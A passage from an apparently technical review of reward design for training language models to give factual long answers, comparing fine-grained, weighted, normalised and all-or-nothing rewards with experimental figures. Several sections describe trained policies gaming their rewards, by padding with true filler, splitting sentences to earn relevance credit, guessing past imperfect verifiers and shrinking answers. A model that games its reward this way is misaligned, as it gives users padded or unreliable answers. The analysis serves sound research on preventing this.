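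The method first checks the final answer. If it is wrong, every token of the reasoning gets a reward of −1. If it is right, a small verifier compares each sentence of the reasoning with the supplied text, and the sentence gets +1 if the text supports it and −1 if not.

The policy can raise its reward by writing true sentences that add nothing, since each earns another +1. Nie, Deng and colleagues therefore penalize repetition. A program finds the earlier sentence closest in meaning to each new one. If the similarity exceeds 0.9, the new sentence loses 0.2 for each time the earlier one has been repeated, including this time. The first repetition of a true sentence earns 0.8, the second 0.6, and the fifth nothing. A second penalty covers repeated phrases.

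When the verifier finds an unsupported sentence, the method also cuts the reasoning just before it and has the policy continue again from there. The two versions share the same beginning, so any difference between their rewards comes entirely from what follows. This gives GRPO some information about which part of the text affected the reward, which it normally lacks.

Averaged over five test sets, 66.2% of the small model's answers were faithful to the text before training, 77.3% after GRPO and 79.8% with the full method. Answer accuracy, measured by word overlap with the reference answer, was 44.9% before training, 38.7% after GRPO and 62.3% with the full method. Removing the deduction for repetition lowered faithfulness by only 1.9 points and accuracy by 1.2. Removing the second attempts lowered faithfulness much more, to 67.2%, which is only one point above its level before training, so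 sentence rewards by themselves did little for faithfulness here.

The deduction would also give limited protection in a long answer, because it penalizes sentences that resemble earlier ones but not new filler claims. A developer would still need a relevance reward.

### When wrong labels do harm

Locating errors makes training depend more on the verifier's individual judgements. Li, Guo and colleagues tested this by corrupting the labels (last two rows of the table). Leaving 20% of the wrong tokens unmarked lowered BALTO's overall score by 9%, to slightly above ordinary GRPO's. Marking 20% of the supported tokens as wrong lowered it by 38%, to well below GRPO's, although the researchers did not add the same noise to GRPO's reward.

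False alarms add more noise than missed errors at the same rate, because errors are rare. Suppose an answer of 1,000 tokens contains 28 wrong tokens and 400 in supported claims. Missing 20% of the errors affects about 6 tokens. Marking 20% of the supported tokens as wrong affects 80, so about three quarters of the penalties fall on correct text. Each false alarm also has a large effect on its token, whose advantage drops from a small positive number to −1.

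A verifier's consistent mistakes may be worse than random ones. Suppose it always rejects a certain true claim because the evidence is hard to find, and all eight answers in a group contain that claim. Under ordinary GRPO, the mistake lowers every score by a similar amount, and subtracting the group average mostly removes it. BALTO doesn't compare answers this way, so it penalises the claim all eight times. This follows from the formulas, but none of these experiments tested it. Real verifiers do make consistent mistakes. For example, the fact detector has trouble with sentences that heavily rephrase their sources.

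Locating errors is most likely to help when answers are long, errors are few and confined to short passages, and the verifier rarely rejects true statements. Supplied documents make the last condition easier to meet. Even in BALTO's favourable setting, human checkers agreed with only 81% of the verifier's flags. When a policy writes from memory and the verifier relies on web searches, many flagged claims may just be hard to look up, and one score per answer may be safer. Before training, a developer can have people check a sample of flagged statements to measure the share of flags that are wrong. This share matters because even a low error rate on true statements can produce more false alarms than there are real errors.

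## Weighting the three rewards

Training adds the rewards together wherever they occur in an answer, so relevant and complete sentences can make up for a false one. The weights determine how much relevance or completeness it takes to do so. In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues gave relevance a weight of 0.3, facts 0.5 and completeness 0.3. They then varied the relevance weight and removed each reward in turn.

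### The question-answering experiment

Wu and colleagues compared four versions of T5-large on the QA-FEEDBACK questions. The first, the starting policy, was trained to imitate 1,000 human-written answers. The second was trained to imitate the human answers to all 3,853 training questions. The other two began from the starting policy and were trained with PPO, one on a preference score and the other on the three separate rewards. A PPO run took about 15 hours on two Nvidia A100 processors, and using three detectors instead of one reward model added about 1% to the training time. The scores below are averages over three runs.

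| Training | Relevance | Facts | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.513 | 0.749 | −0.053 |
| Imitation of all human answers | 0.508 | 0.756 | 0.044 |
| Preference score | 0.482 | 0.781 | 0.101 |
| Three separate rewards | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 |

The relevance score is the share of sub-sentences in which the detector found no error, and the factual score is the share of sentences with none. The completeness score is the detector's average score, which has no natural zero. Preference training improved factual accuracy and completeness but made the answers less relevant. Training with the separate rewards improved both further and kept relevance at its original level.

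These scores favour the separate rewards, because the detectors that produced them are the same ones that policy trained on. Wu and colleagues therefore had their workers mark errors in answers to 200 test questions. The workers found fewer factual errors after training on separate rewards than in any other version's answers. They also found fewer relevance errors than in the answers of the starting policy or the preference-trained one. On completeness, they compared answers in pairs:

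| Separate rewards compared with | More complete | Equal | Less complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 23.0% | 65.5% | 11.5% |
| Imitation of all human answers | 22.0% | 61.0% | 17.0% |
| Preference score | 19.5% | 71.0% | 9.5% |

The workers also judged overall quality, rating the answers from separate rewards better than the preference-trained ones on 30.5% of questions, worse on 24.5% and equal on 45%. That is 61 wins to 49, and two equally good policies would produce a gap at least this large more than a quarter of the time. The evidence for better completeness than preference training is stronger, at 39 wins to 19. So the experiment gives good evidence of fewer errors and more complete answers, but only weak evidence that people like the answers better overall. Still, the preference-trained policy didn't win on overall quality, even though it was trained for overall preference.

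### Varying the relevance weight

Wu and colleagues next changed the relevance weight and kept the other two fixed.

| Relevance weight | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 110 |

Wu and colleagues don't state the unit of length, but it is probably tokens, because they capped answers at 200 tokens and one later average is close to that limit. Raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.4 lost most of the improvement in factual accuracy, leaving a score of 0.760, compared with 0.749 before training. They read 30 sets of answers by hand, and 24 followed the pattern in the table.

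Giving the relevance reward a high weight made answers less accurate. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the relevance detector penalising background information, which leads the policy to answer directly and take less from the passages. Background copied from a passage is usually correct, whereas most of the factual errors were in direct answers.

Some of the gain to 0.860 at the lowest relevance weight could therefore come from extra background sentences. For example, if 60% of direct answers and 95% of background sentences are correct, an answer with one sentence of each kind has an average factual score of 0.78. Adding two more background sentences raises it to 0.86, although the direct answer is no more reliable. Wu and colleagues don't report separate scores for direct answers and background, so it's unclear whether this happened.

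The rewards also conflicted during training. In the main run, the factual reward rose throughout. The relevance reward rose quickly for about 250 steps and then declined, while the completeness reward fell at first and then recovered. The policy seems to have cut text at first and later put some of it back.

### Removing one reward

The ablation sets one weight to zero at a time. Wu and colleagues ran it on the development questions, so the scores differ slightly from those above.

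| Training | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 97 |
| All three rewards | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| No relevance reward | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
| No factual reward | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
| No completeness reward | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

Training with only the relevance and completeness rewards lowered the factual score to 0.640, from 0.735 before reinforcement learning. The trained policy gave short, direct answers, ignored the passages and made up many of its facts. This comparison is fairer than most in the experiment because neither this policy nor the starting policy had trained on the fact detector, so neither had learned to exploit its mistakes.

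Removing the relevance reward instead made the answers longer. The policy copied long stretches of the passages, and its average answer grew to 179, near the cap. Completeness rose sharply, but the ROUGE score, which measures overlap in wording with the human-written answers, fell from 44.3 to 38.5. The factual score was also lower than with all three rewards, which doesn't fit the earlier pattern of accuracy rising as the relevance weight falls. Perhaps the fact detector is less reliable on such long answers, or the cap cut off some final sentences.

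The completeness reward mattered least. Without it, answers became slightly shorter and more relevant, and facts fell only from 0.825 to 0.799.

### The price of a false sentence

The weights imply an exchange rate between relevance and truth, since each sub-sentence gains or loses 0.3 for relevance and each sentence gains or loses 0.5 for accuracy. Ignoring completeness and the KL penalty, a false but relevant sentence with two sub-sentences earns

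0.3 + 0.3 − 0.5 = +0.1.

The policy earns more reward by writing this sentence than by leaving it out. The total would be −0.2 with one sub-sentence and +0.4 with three, so adding a comma can turn a negative total positive. The false sentence "It takes longer for water to boil at high altitudes" earned −0.2 in the earlier example, but "At high altitudes, water takes longer to boil" makes the same claim in two sub-sentences and would earn +0.1.

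A true sentence still earns 1.0 more than a false one of the same form, so training favours the right answer whenever the policy can find it. The trouble comes when it can't, and has to choose between guessing and saying nothing. If a guess has a probability p of being right and consists of one relevant sub-sentence, its average reward is

0.3 + 0.5p − 0.5(1 − p) = p − 0.2.

Guessing raises the expected reward whenever the chance of being right, p, is above 20%. With two sub-sentences, the average reward from guessing is p + 0.1, so even a guess with no chance of being right raises the expected reward.

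An imperfect detector makes guessing even more attractive. Wu and colleagues' fact detector caught just over 80% of false direct answers. At 80%, a false answer of one relevant sub-sentence loses 0.5 four times in five and gains 0.5 otherwise, for an average of −0.3. The relevance reward cancels this, so the false answer has no net penalty on average.

The same arithmetic fits what happened when Wu and colleagues changed the relevance weight. For sentences with two sub-sentences, the rewards are:

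| Relevance weight | False but relevant | True but irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| 0.3 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.2 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

When the relevance reward has a weight of 0.4, a relevant but false statement gets a net positive reward, while a true but irrelevant one gets a net negative reward. This setting produced the shortest and least accurate answers. At a weight of 0.2, the false statement gets the negative reward and the irrelevant one the positive reward. The answers at this setting were the longest and had the highest factual score.

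The two omitted terms, the KL penalty and the completeness reward, can change a total as small as +0.1. The KL penalty had a strength of 0.3 in this experiment, so it cancels a reward of 0.1 once a sentence is 1.4 times as likely as it was at the start, and a reward of 0.3 once the sentence is 2.7 times as likely. The completeness reward can raise or lower the total, since a false sentence may still use a passage sentence that the answer needed.

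### Choosing weights and allowing for length

How much each reward can affect the total depends on both its weight and how many times it is given in an answer. In an answer of four sentences with two sub-sentences each, relevance can contribute anything from −2.4 to +2.4, and factual accuracy from −2 to +2. Completeness is counted only once, at 0.3 times its score. Relevance can therefore change the total more than factual accuracy can, even though factual accuracy has the largest weight.

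A false sentence whose sub-sentences are all relevant gets a negative combined reward for accuracy and relevance only if the factual weight exceeds the relevance weight times the number of sub-sentences. With a relevance weight of 0.3 and up to three sub-sentences per sentence, the factual weight must be above 0.9. Averaging the relevance scores within each sentence is simpler. With a factual weight of 0.5, a false but relevant sentence then gets 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, however many sub-sentences its commas create.

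Averaging over the whole answer stops the policy from getting more reward just by writing more good sentences. But a single flawless sentence then gets the highest possible score for both factual accuracy and relevance, so only the completeness reward discourages very short answers.

Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, ran into this problem at Apple when they trained models to describe images. Their three rewards were the share of a caption's claims that were correct and useful, the share of a reference caption's content that it covered, and the quality of the writing. None of these grows automatically with length. Without a length rule, the average caption length fell from 131 to 81, apparently because shorter captions avoid mistakes. With only an upper limit, the average was still 80. It rose to 203 when they cancelled the writing reward for any caption shorter than half the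 reference or longer than twice its length.

Removing the writing reward, and the length rule with it, produced captions averaging 375 in length. These scored slightly higher on correctness and completeness but much lower when a judge compared them with other models' captions. Answers can therefore be too long or too short, and when a question has a reference answer, that answer gives a natural range for length.

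A developer can fix one weight and search over the others, since multiplying all three weights by the same number only changes their strength relative to the KL penalty. Wu and colleagues fixed the factual weight at 0.5 and tried values from 0 to 0.5 for the other two. They chose the combination that balanced the three rewards and let all of them rise during training.

Much of this search can happen before any training. The developer can work out what a false sentence, a digression and a guess would earn under each candidate setting, and reject settings that reward the wrong ones. They can then score a batch of the policy's existing answers once with each detector, recombine the scores under different weights, and read the highest-scoring answers for each weighting. Only a few settings then need a full training run. The developer still has to decide how many omissions are as bad as one false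 statement, which depends on what people will use the answers for.

Small changes to the weights may have no effect if one reward is much easier to earn than another. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems correctly and within a length limit. The model learned to keep its answers short long before it became more accurate. Cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers to a set of competition problems by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a cut to 0.25 clearly raised that share. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better than changing its weight.

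### Adding rewards under GRPO

Wu and colleagues used PPO, but much of the newer work on long answers uses GRPO, which divides each answer's score by the spread of scores within a group of answers. If a developer adds the rewards together before this step, the reward that varies most within the group largely determines the result, whatever its importance. *MO-GRPO* (2025) warns that training can therefore ignore a reward with low variance.

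The problem could easily arise with accuracy rewards. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), a method for making long answers more factual, adds three rewards with equal weights and trains with GRPO. Relevance is a yes-or-no verdict, so it is often 0 for some answers in a group and 1 for others. The other two rewards are shares of claims, and factual precision may differ by only a few points within a group.

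Take an invented group of four answers with equal weights for precision and relevance:

| Answer | Precision | Relevance | Advantage if added first | Advantage if normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.90 | 0 | −0.91 | +0.34 |
| F | 0.86 | 1 | +1.08 | +1.45 |
| G | 0.82 | 0 | −1.08 | −1.45 |
| H | 0.78 | 1 | +0.91 | −0.34 |

When the rewards are added before being normalized, the relevance verdict determines the sign of every advantage, and training encourages H, the least accurate answer. The last column shows the advantages when each reward is normalized before adding, by subtracting its group average and dividing by its standard deviation. Precision then counts as much as relevance, and the advantages of E and H change sign.

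Liu and colleagues call this method GDPO and add a final step that rescales the advantages across the whole batch. They designed it to solve a related problem, in which GRPO erases differences between groups. Suppose a group has two answers, each scored on two pass-or-fail tests. If one answer fails both tests, GRPO gives the other the same advantage (0.71) whether it passes one test or both. GDPO gives it 0.71 for passing one and 1.41 for passing both.

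Liu and colleagues tested the method on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had to call software tools correctly and in the required format. Before training, the model's accuracy was 17.9%, and 4.7% of its answers were correctly formatted. Averaged over five runs, training with GRPO raised these figures to 30.2% and 76.3%, and training with GDPO raised them to 32.8% and 80.7%.

The image captions are a closer parallel to long answers, and the difference was much larger there. On a measure that combines correctness and completeness, Ye and colleagues' model scored 43.3 before training and 52.0 after training with separately normalised rewards. When they added the same three rewards together before normalising, the score fell to 38.0, lower than before training. The captions also became shorter, with an average length of 96.

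Separate normalisation also has drawbacks. In the invented group, the four precision scores are spaced only four points apart, and a verifier's mistakes could easily produce differences of that size. Dividing by a small standard deviation inflates them anyway. It also makes the trade-off between the rewards vary from question to question. A four-point loss of precision lowers the precision advantage by 0.9 in this group, where the standard deviation is about 0.045, but would lower it by only 0.2 in a group where the standard deviation is 0.20. The developer therefore can't say in advance how heavily a false sentence will be penalised. The method also fails to preserve some differences between answers. If the accurate answers in a group are exactly the incomplete ones, and both rewards are pass-or-fail with equal weights, the two advantages cancel and the policy learns nothing from the group.

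*DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026), a study at Alibaba, found a much worse outcome with GDPO. It trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with rewards for accuracy and for staying within a length limit. The model's average accuracy was 25.8% before training, 39.0% after training on a plain weighted sum of the rewards and only 13.4% after GDPO. The GDPO model met the length limit 98% of the time, so it had apparently learned to satisfy the easier reward at the expense of accuracy. Separate normalisation without GDPO's final batch step reached 38.8%, which suggests that separate normalisation alone didn't cause the low accuracy.

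Their alternative, DVAO, gives more weight to rewards that vary more within the group. Algebraically, this gives the original weighted sum, divided by a different number than in GRPO. DVAO reached 42.2% accuracy and almost always met the length limit. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the weighted sum, but divides it by a number based on the correlations between the rewards. In its programming tests, GDPO came within 0.2 points of GRPO for three of four model sizes and beat it by 1.6 points for the largest. CorrGRPO beat GRPO at every size, by 0.8 to 4.2 points. Neither DVAO nor CorrGRPO would change the order of the four invented answers, so H would keep its positive advantage. Both methods adjust how strongly each group affects training, but a widely varying reward can still determine which answers rank highest.

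Another approach lowers the weight of any reward that is already near its maximum. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, multiply each weight by the share of the possible reward that the policy has yet to earn, raised to an adjustable power. In their mathematics experiments, this gave higher accuracy than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, though each setting had only one training run. The easy rewards in those experiments were for length and format. If factual accuracy were the reward near its maximum, the method would reduce its weight once the policy had become accurate. Wang and colleagues note that nothing in the method forces the policy to keep its gains.

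None of these methods is clearly best, and apart from the captions, the tests used tasks with short, checkable results. A developer training on long answers can at least measure how much each reward varies within groups before training starts. If one varies ten times as much as another, dividing each by a constant based on its typical spread puts them on a similar scale. Because the constants are the same for every question, this doesn't inflate tiny differences in particular groups, and it keeps the penalty for a false sentence fixed relative to the penalties for other faults.

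## Choosing between a summed score and an all-or-nothing score

Before setting any weights, a developer has to decide how much credit an answer with a few errors deserves. A factual reward can give partial credit, so that an answer with nine true claims out of ten still scores well, or it can give nothing to an answer with any error. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose partial credit and added terms for detail and relevance, while Chen, Asai and colleagues chose the all-or-nothing reward. A newer paper, *Only Say What You Know*, tests its own method, calibration-aware generation, against both.

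In an invented example, two answers respond to the same question. Answer A makes 10 claims, 9 of them supported, and answer B makes 40, 30 of them supported. A is more accurate, at 90% against 75%, but B contains 21 more supported claims and 9 more unsupported ones. The two designs score this pair very differently.

### Partial credit plus detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' reward is

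reward = F/(T + 1) + λ · ln(1 + F) + μ · J,

where F is the number of supported claims and T the number of all claims, as counted by VeriScore. J is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one that the starting model writes, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the value of detail and of winning the judge's comparison. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

| Setting | Answer A | Answer B |
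|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.01, no judge win | 0.841 | 0.766 |
| λ = 0.1, no judge win | 1.048 | 1.075 |
| λ = 0.01, judge prefers only B (μ = 0.1) | 0.841 | 0.866 |

A scores higher when λ, the weight on detail, is small. B scores higher once λ passes about 0.076, or at the smaller weight if the judge favors only B. So whether 21 more facts make up for nine more errors depends on λ and the judge's decision.

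The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero when an answer makes no claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* points out that, as a side effect, answers with more claims score higher at equal precision. An answer with one true claim and no false ones scores 0.50, while nine true claims score 0.90 and 49 score 0.98. So even with λ at zero, the policy can't get a high score by stating one safe fact.

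The formula also implies a threshold for adding a claim. With λ at zero, one more claim raises the expected reward exactly when its chance of being supported exceeds F/(T + 1), the answer's current score. The threshold is 82% for A and 73% for B, and raising λ to 0.1 lowers these to 73% and 65%. It is very low for a very inaccurate answer and rises only as the answers improve. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' starting model wrote biographies with a precision of about 26%, and in a typical one, adding a claim with a 30% chance of being right would have raised the expected reward.

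### What the judge contributes

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues designed the reward for models that write out their reasoning before answering, because such models made more factual errors than ordinary ones. DeepSeek-R1's factual precision averaged 44.7% on six sets of long-form questions, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without the long reasoning. They started from Llama 3.1 8B and had another model write 7,000 factual questions. The Llama model wrote ten answers to each of 3,000 questions, and they trained it to imitate the most accurate answer to each. They then trained it with GRPO on the other 4,000, using four answers per question.

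The table shows averages over the six question sets. The win rate compares each model with the starting model.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
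| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model in the third row, trained on precision and detail, had the highest precision in the table and well over 50% more supported claims than the starting model, but its answers did worst with the judge. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues looked at the answers and found that the model had added general statements that were true but less relevant. They saw a more extreme case of this when they asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes and got a lecture on immigration law. A developer who tracked only the two factual measures would have picked this model.

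Adding the judge to the precision reward lowered precision by 1.6 points and raised the win rate by 11 points. The paper presents this version as its main model, so its main result comes from a reward with no separate term for detail. It describes the version with all three terms and λ at 0.01 as equally reasonable for someone who wants fuller answers.

When asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, for example, the starting model invented a founder and a yearly number of emergency visits. The trained model left both out, still said the emergency department was among the city's busiest, and added the street address.

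A reward of 0.1 for winning the judge's comparison limits filler, but adding enough filler can still raise the total score. If answer A wins the comparison and λ is zero, it scores 0.918. Adding 14 certainly true but irrelevant claims would raise its precision term from 0.818 to 0.920, so it would score higher even if it lost the comparison. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found that the reward rises with the number of filler claims in a biography, and its rerun with a tenth of the original training did not match the published gains.

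DPO on pairs chosen for accuracy reached almost the same precision (67.8%) but a win rate of only 37.8%. The pairs didn't take relevance into account, so this comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning itself was better. No person checked the answers, but the evaluation used a stronger judge (GPT-4o) than the training did (Llama 3.1 8B), which makes it less likely that the policy had simply learned one judge's preferences. The 54.4% win rate is an average. On the hardest set of questions it was 47.1%, while precision rose from 22.2% to 54.8%.

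### One point for an answer without contradictions

Chen, Asai and colleagues give an answer a reward of 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. Answers A and B both score 0 if the pages contradict at least one error in each. If no page contradicts A's single unsupported claim, A scores 1.

The researchers compared several rewards by training Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model that had already been through its developer's full training. The long answers were biographies and descriptions of other people, places and things. AlpacaEval is a general test in which a judge model compares answers to everyday requests, with an adjustment for length.

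| Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| DPO on accuracy | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| General quality judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| All-or-nothing | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The quality judge gave each answer a single overall mark from 0 to 10. Training on these marks made long answers less accurate and hardly changed the AlpacaEval score. One pair of answers that Chen, Asai and colleagues examined may show why. When they corrected the factual error in the worse answer, the judge raised that answer's mark by only 0.1. The marks depended much more on how fully the answer covered the subject.

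VeriScore nearly matched the all-or-nothing reward's accuracy on long answers but lowered the AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, the accuracy gap was wider, with 46.9% false claims for VeriScore and 37.7% for the all-or-nothing reward. The AlpacaEval gap was narrower, with scores of 38.4 and 43.0 from a starting score of 41.7.

These figures do not show that the all-or-nothing reward is better than Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' full reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues describe their VeriScore baseline as a reward from claim checking and mention neither a detail term nor a relevance judge. The baseline therefore resembles the precision-only reward, which also lowered the win rate in Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' experiment. A fair comparison would train the same starting model with the all-or-nothing reward and with precision plus the judge.

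### What the policy keeps and what it declines to answer

In a test on biographies, a policy trained with a reward that punishes any error mostly dropped false claims and kept nearly as many correct ones. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, with false claims falling from about 21 to 5 and correct claims from 8.8 to 8.6.

The model learned to abstain on short questions. The prompt told it to say "I don't know" when uncertain, which the original Qwen3-8B rarely did. Saying "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns the full reward of 1. After training, the model abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test about well-known and obscure subjects, and on 27.5% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA. Of the PopQA questions it attempted, it got 40.2% right, compared with 22.3% before training. On GPQA the figure was 60.9%, up from 49.4%.

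These gains came with slightly fewer right answers. Out of 100 PopQA questions, the trained model answered about 18 correctly and 27 incorrectly, and declined the rest. The original model gave a couple more right answers, but 71 wrong ones. When Chen, Asai and colleagues required an answer to every question, the trained model was about as accurate as the original (20.6% against 20.2%), so training had not reduced its knowledge. Training had made it better at withholding wrong answers, though it still withheld some right ones.

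### Why the all-or-nothing reward is hard to game

Under partial credit, adding true but unnecessary claims raises the score of an answer with errors, because the errors become a smaller share of its claims. Under the all-or-nothing reward, an added claim can only leave the reward unchanged or reduce it to zero.

Chen, Asai and colleagues tested three variants that help show which features of the reward matter. In the first, they turned VeriScore into a yes-or-no reward by giving 1 to any answer above 0.5. Answer quality still fell. A policy can pass this kind of threshold by adding enough supported claims to offset its errors. In the second, they rewarded the share of claims that nothing contradicted, and the policy moved towards true but less relevant statements. In the third, the same verifier read the whole answer but rated it from 0 to 10, and the policy learned which styles the verifier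 rated highly. A yes-or-no score, a check only for contradictions and a judgement of the whole answer were each insufficient alone, but the reward worked when it combined all three.

The all-or-nothing score also gives every flawless answer the same reward, so at the ideal end point of training with a KL penalty, flawless answers keep their original probabilities relative to one another. The reward doesn't favor one style of flawless answer over another, which may be why the AlpacaEval score was preserved.

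Length is the exception. Long answers are less often flawless, so the reward would make answers shorter even though it doesn't measure length. Suppose each claim has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, and the verifier catches every error. An answer with 10 claims is then flawless 35% of the time, and one with 40 claims only 1.5% of the time. If the starting policy writes 10-claim answers 20% of the time and 40-claim answers 80% of the time, the 10-claim answers make up about 86% of its flawless answers, and the ideal end point has the same mix.

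In practice, training stops before reaching that end point, and a stronger KL penalty keeps the policy further from it. With a KL coefficient of 0.001, Chen, Asai and colleagues saw the policy collapse into very short, uninformative answers, which reduced false claims but also lowered the AlpacaEval score. A coefficient of 0.003 prevented this. Oddly, they also report using 0.001 for their main Qwen3-8B run, and they don't name the model they used to test the penalty. The safe value probably depends on the model and the length of training, so a developer should track the number of supported claims during training instead of copying either coefficient.

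### Different rewards for short and long answers

Chen, Asai and colleagues use one reward for every kind of question, while *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses two. For short questions, a right answer earns 1, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0, with −0.2 for a response in the wrong format. Guessing therefore has a higher expected reward than refusing whenever the chance of being right exceeds 10%. Under Chen, Asai and colleagues' reward, a guess is never worth more than an abstention.

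Wang and colleagues give a long answer a score of 1 if every claim is supported and 0 otherwise. Unlike Chen, Asai and colleagues, they also give 0 if the answer makes a claim that the reference text doesn't mention. They then subtract up to 0.2 for garbled text and up to 0.2 for thin content. The penalty for thin content ranges from 0.2 for an answer that is just sufficient to 0 for a rich one.

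These numbers make refusing far more attractive in long answers than in short ones. A refusal makes no claims, so none can be unsupported, and it earns 0.8 even after the full penalty for thin content. A detailed answer has a higher expected score only if its chance of being entirely correct is above 80%. With ten claims, each must be right about 98% of the time. Wang and colleagues found that their trained Qwen3-4B refused about 30% of a set of difficult biography requests.

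They also removed the KL penalty, and answers became shorter on all three of their long-form tests:

| Qwen3-4B | Flawless answers | Claims per answer | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a document, before | 47.1% | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Questions with a document, after | 79.4% | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Biographies, before | 5.0% | 16.6 | 4.8 |
| Biographies, after | 44.2% | 8.0 | 6.1 |
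| LongFact, before | 38.0% | 22.6 | 20.3 |
| LongFact, after | 73.0% | 14.7 | 14.3 |

The last column multiplies the number of claims by the share that were supported. The biographies improved in both respects, perhaps because most of their claims had been false. Where the model was already fairly accurate, it lost 30 to 45% of its supported claims. Chen, Asai and colleagues' figure of 8.8 correct claims against 8.6 also comes from biographies, with a model that got most claims wrong, so it may not apply to subjects that the model knows well.

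Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to keep the detail. One rewarded an answer if a judge found it more informative than the original model's. This did not increase the number of claims. They attribute this to the judge preferring the shorter, more accurate answers, even though it was instructed to ignore accuracy. The other rewarded the number of claims relative to the original answer. Answers got longer, but this method had the lowest accuracy of the three methods on all three tests.

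They also compared the yes-or-no factual score with a score based on the share of supported claims, leaving the rest of the reward unchanged. Training with the share gave slightly better results when they counted individual claims, but the number of flawless answers differed little. The gap between partial credit and all-or-nothing scoring was much smaller here than in Chen, Asai and colleagues' experiment, possibly because both versions had the same penalty for thin content, which partly constrained how much the policy wrote.

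The learned caution may also depend on the prompt. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues invited the model, in half of its training prompts, to say when it didn't know. When they tested it on unanswerable questions without this instruction, it recognised none of them as unanswerable. They recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before every conversation. Chen, Asai and colleagues' short-answer test included such an instruction, so their abstention rates may not hold without one.

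### Adding detail to an all-or-nothing score

Combining the two designs looks attractive: keep the strict factual score and add something for detail and relevance. Largely the same team tried this in a later paper, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*. One of their rewards is

G + 0.1 · ln(1 + F) + 0.1 · J,

where G is 1 if every factual sentence has support and 0 otherwise, F counts supported sentences, and J is a judge's preference over the starting model's answer.

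This breaks the tie between answers A and B, but in a questionable way. Both have G = 0, but if each claim fills one sentence, A gets 0.23 for detail and B gets 0.34, so B scores higher. After the first error, further errors don't lower the score, while each additional true statement still raises it a little. A policy that has already made an error, or is likely to make one, therefore does better if it keeps guessing. The strict score was meant to discourage this, and the problem matters most on hard questions, where few answers are flawless.

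*From Refuse to Richness* also tests a checklist. Two large models each list what a good answer should contain, and a third merges the lists. Required points contribute up to 0.8 of the coverage score, and optional points contribute the rest only if the answer covers all the required ones. The fullest version of the reward gives 0.5 for a flawless answer, plus 0.4 times coverage, plus 0.1 for winning the judge's comparison.

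The next table shows Qwen3-4B on questions that come with a document, averaged over two judge models.

| Reward | Flawless answers | Checklist coverage | Factual sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44% | 60% | 9.5 |
| All-or-nothing | 81% | 43% | 4.6 |
| All-or-nothing, detail and judge | 71% | 55% | 8.9 |
| All-or-nothing and checklist | 61% | 72% | 13.8 |
| All-or-nothing, checklist and judge | 58% | 75% | 15.4 |
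| Checklist only | 25% | 85% | 28.4 |

Detail and relevance terms brought answers back to nearly the starting model's length, but the answers still covered less of the checklist than the starting model's did. The checklist rewards raised coverage well above the starting level and kept some of the gain in accuracy. Part of that advantage comes from using the same kind of checklist for training and testing. Creative writing is a fairer test because it has little to do with factual checklists. In that test, a judge preferred the starting model's texts to a fixed comparison model's 20.8% of the time. This rate fell to 10.8% after all-or-nothing training and rose to 29.2% with the checklist and judge added.

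The fall to 10.8% conflicts with Chen, Asai and colleagues' finding that the all-or-nothing reward left general ability intact. This could be because *From Refuse to Richness* penalises every unsupported sentence, whereas Chen, Asai and colleagues penalise only contradictions. The stricter penalty gives a policy more incentive to write short answers, and this tendency could spread to other tasks. In early runs with a second model, answers shortened so quickly that the team added a penalty for very short ones.

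The checklist versions have the same weakness as the detail version, because an answer with ten factual errors gets the same penalty as an answer with one. A developer could fix this by keeping the checklist and replacing the yes-or-no factual score with the share of supported claims, though the paper doesn't report that combination.

### Penalising errors only in competent answers

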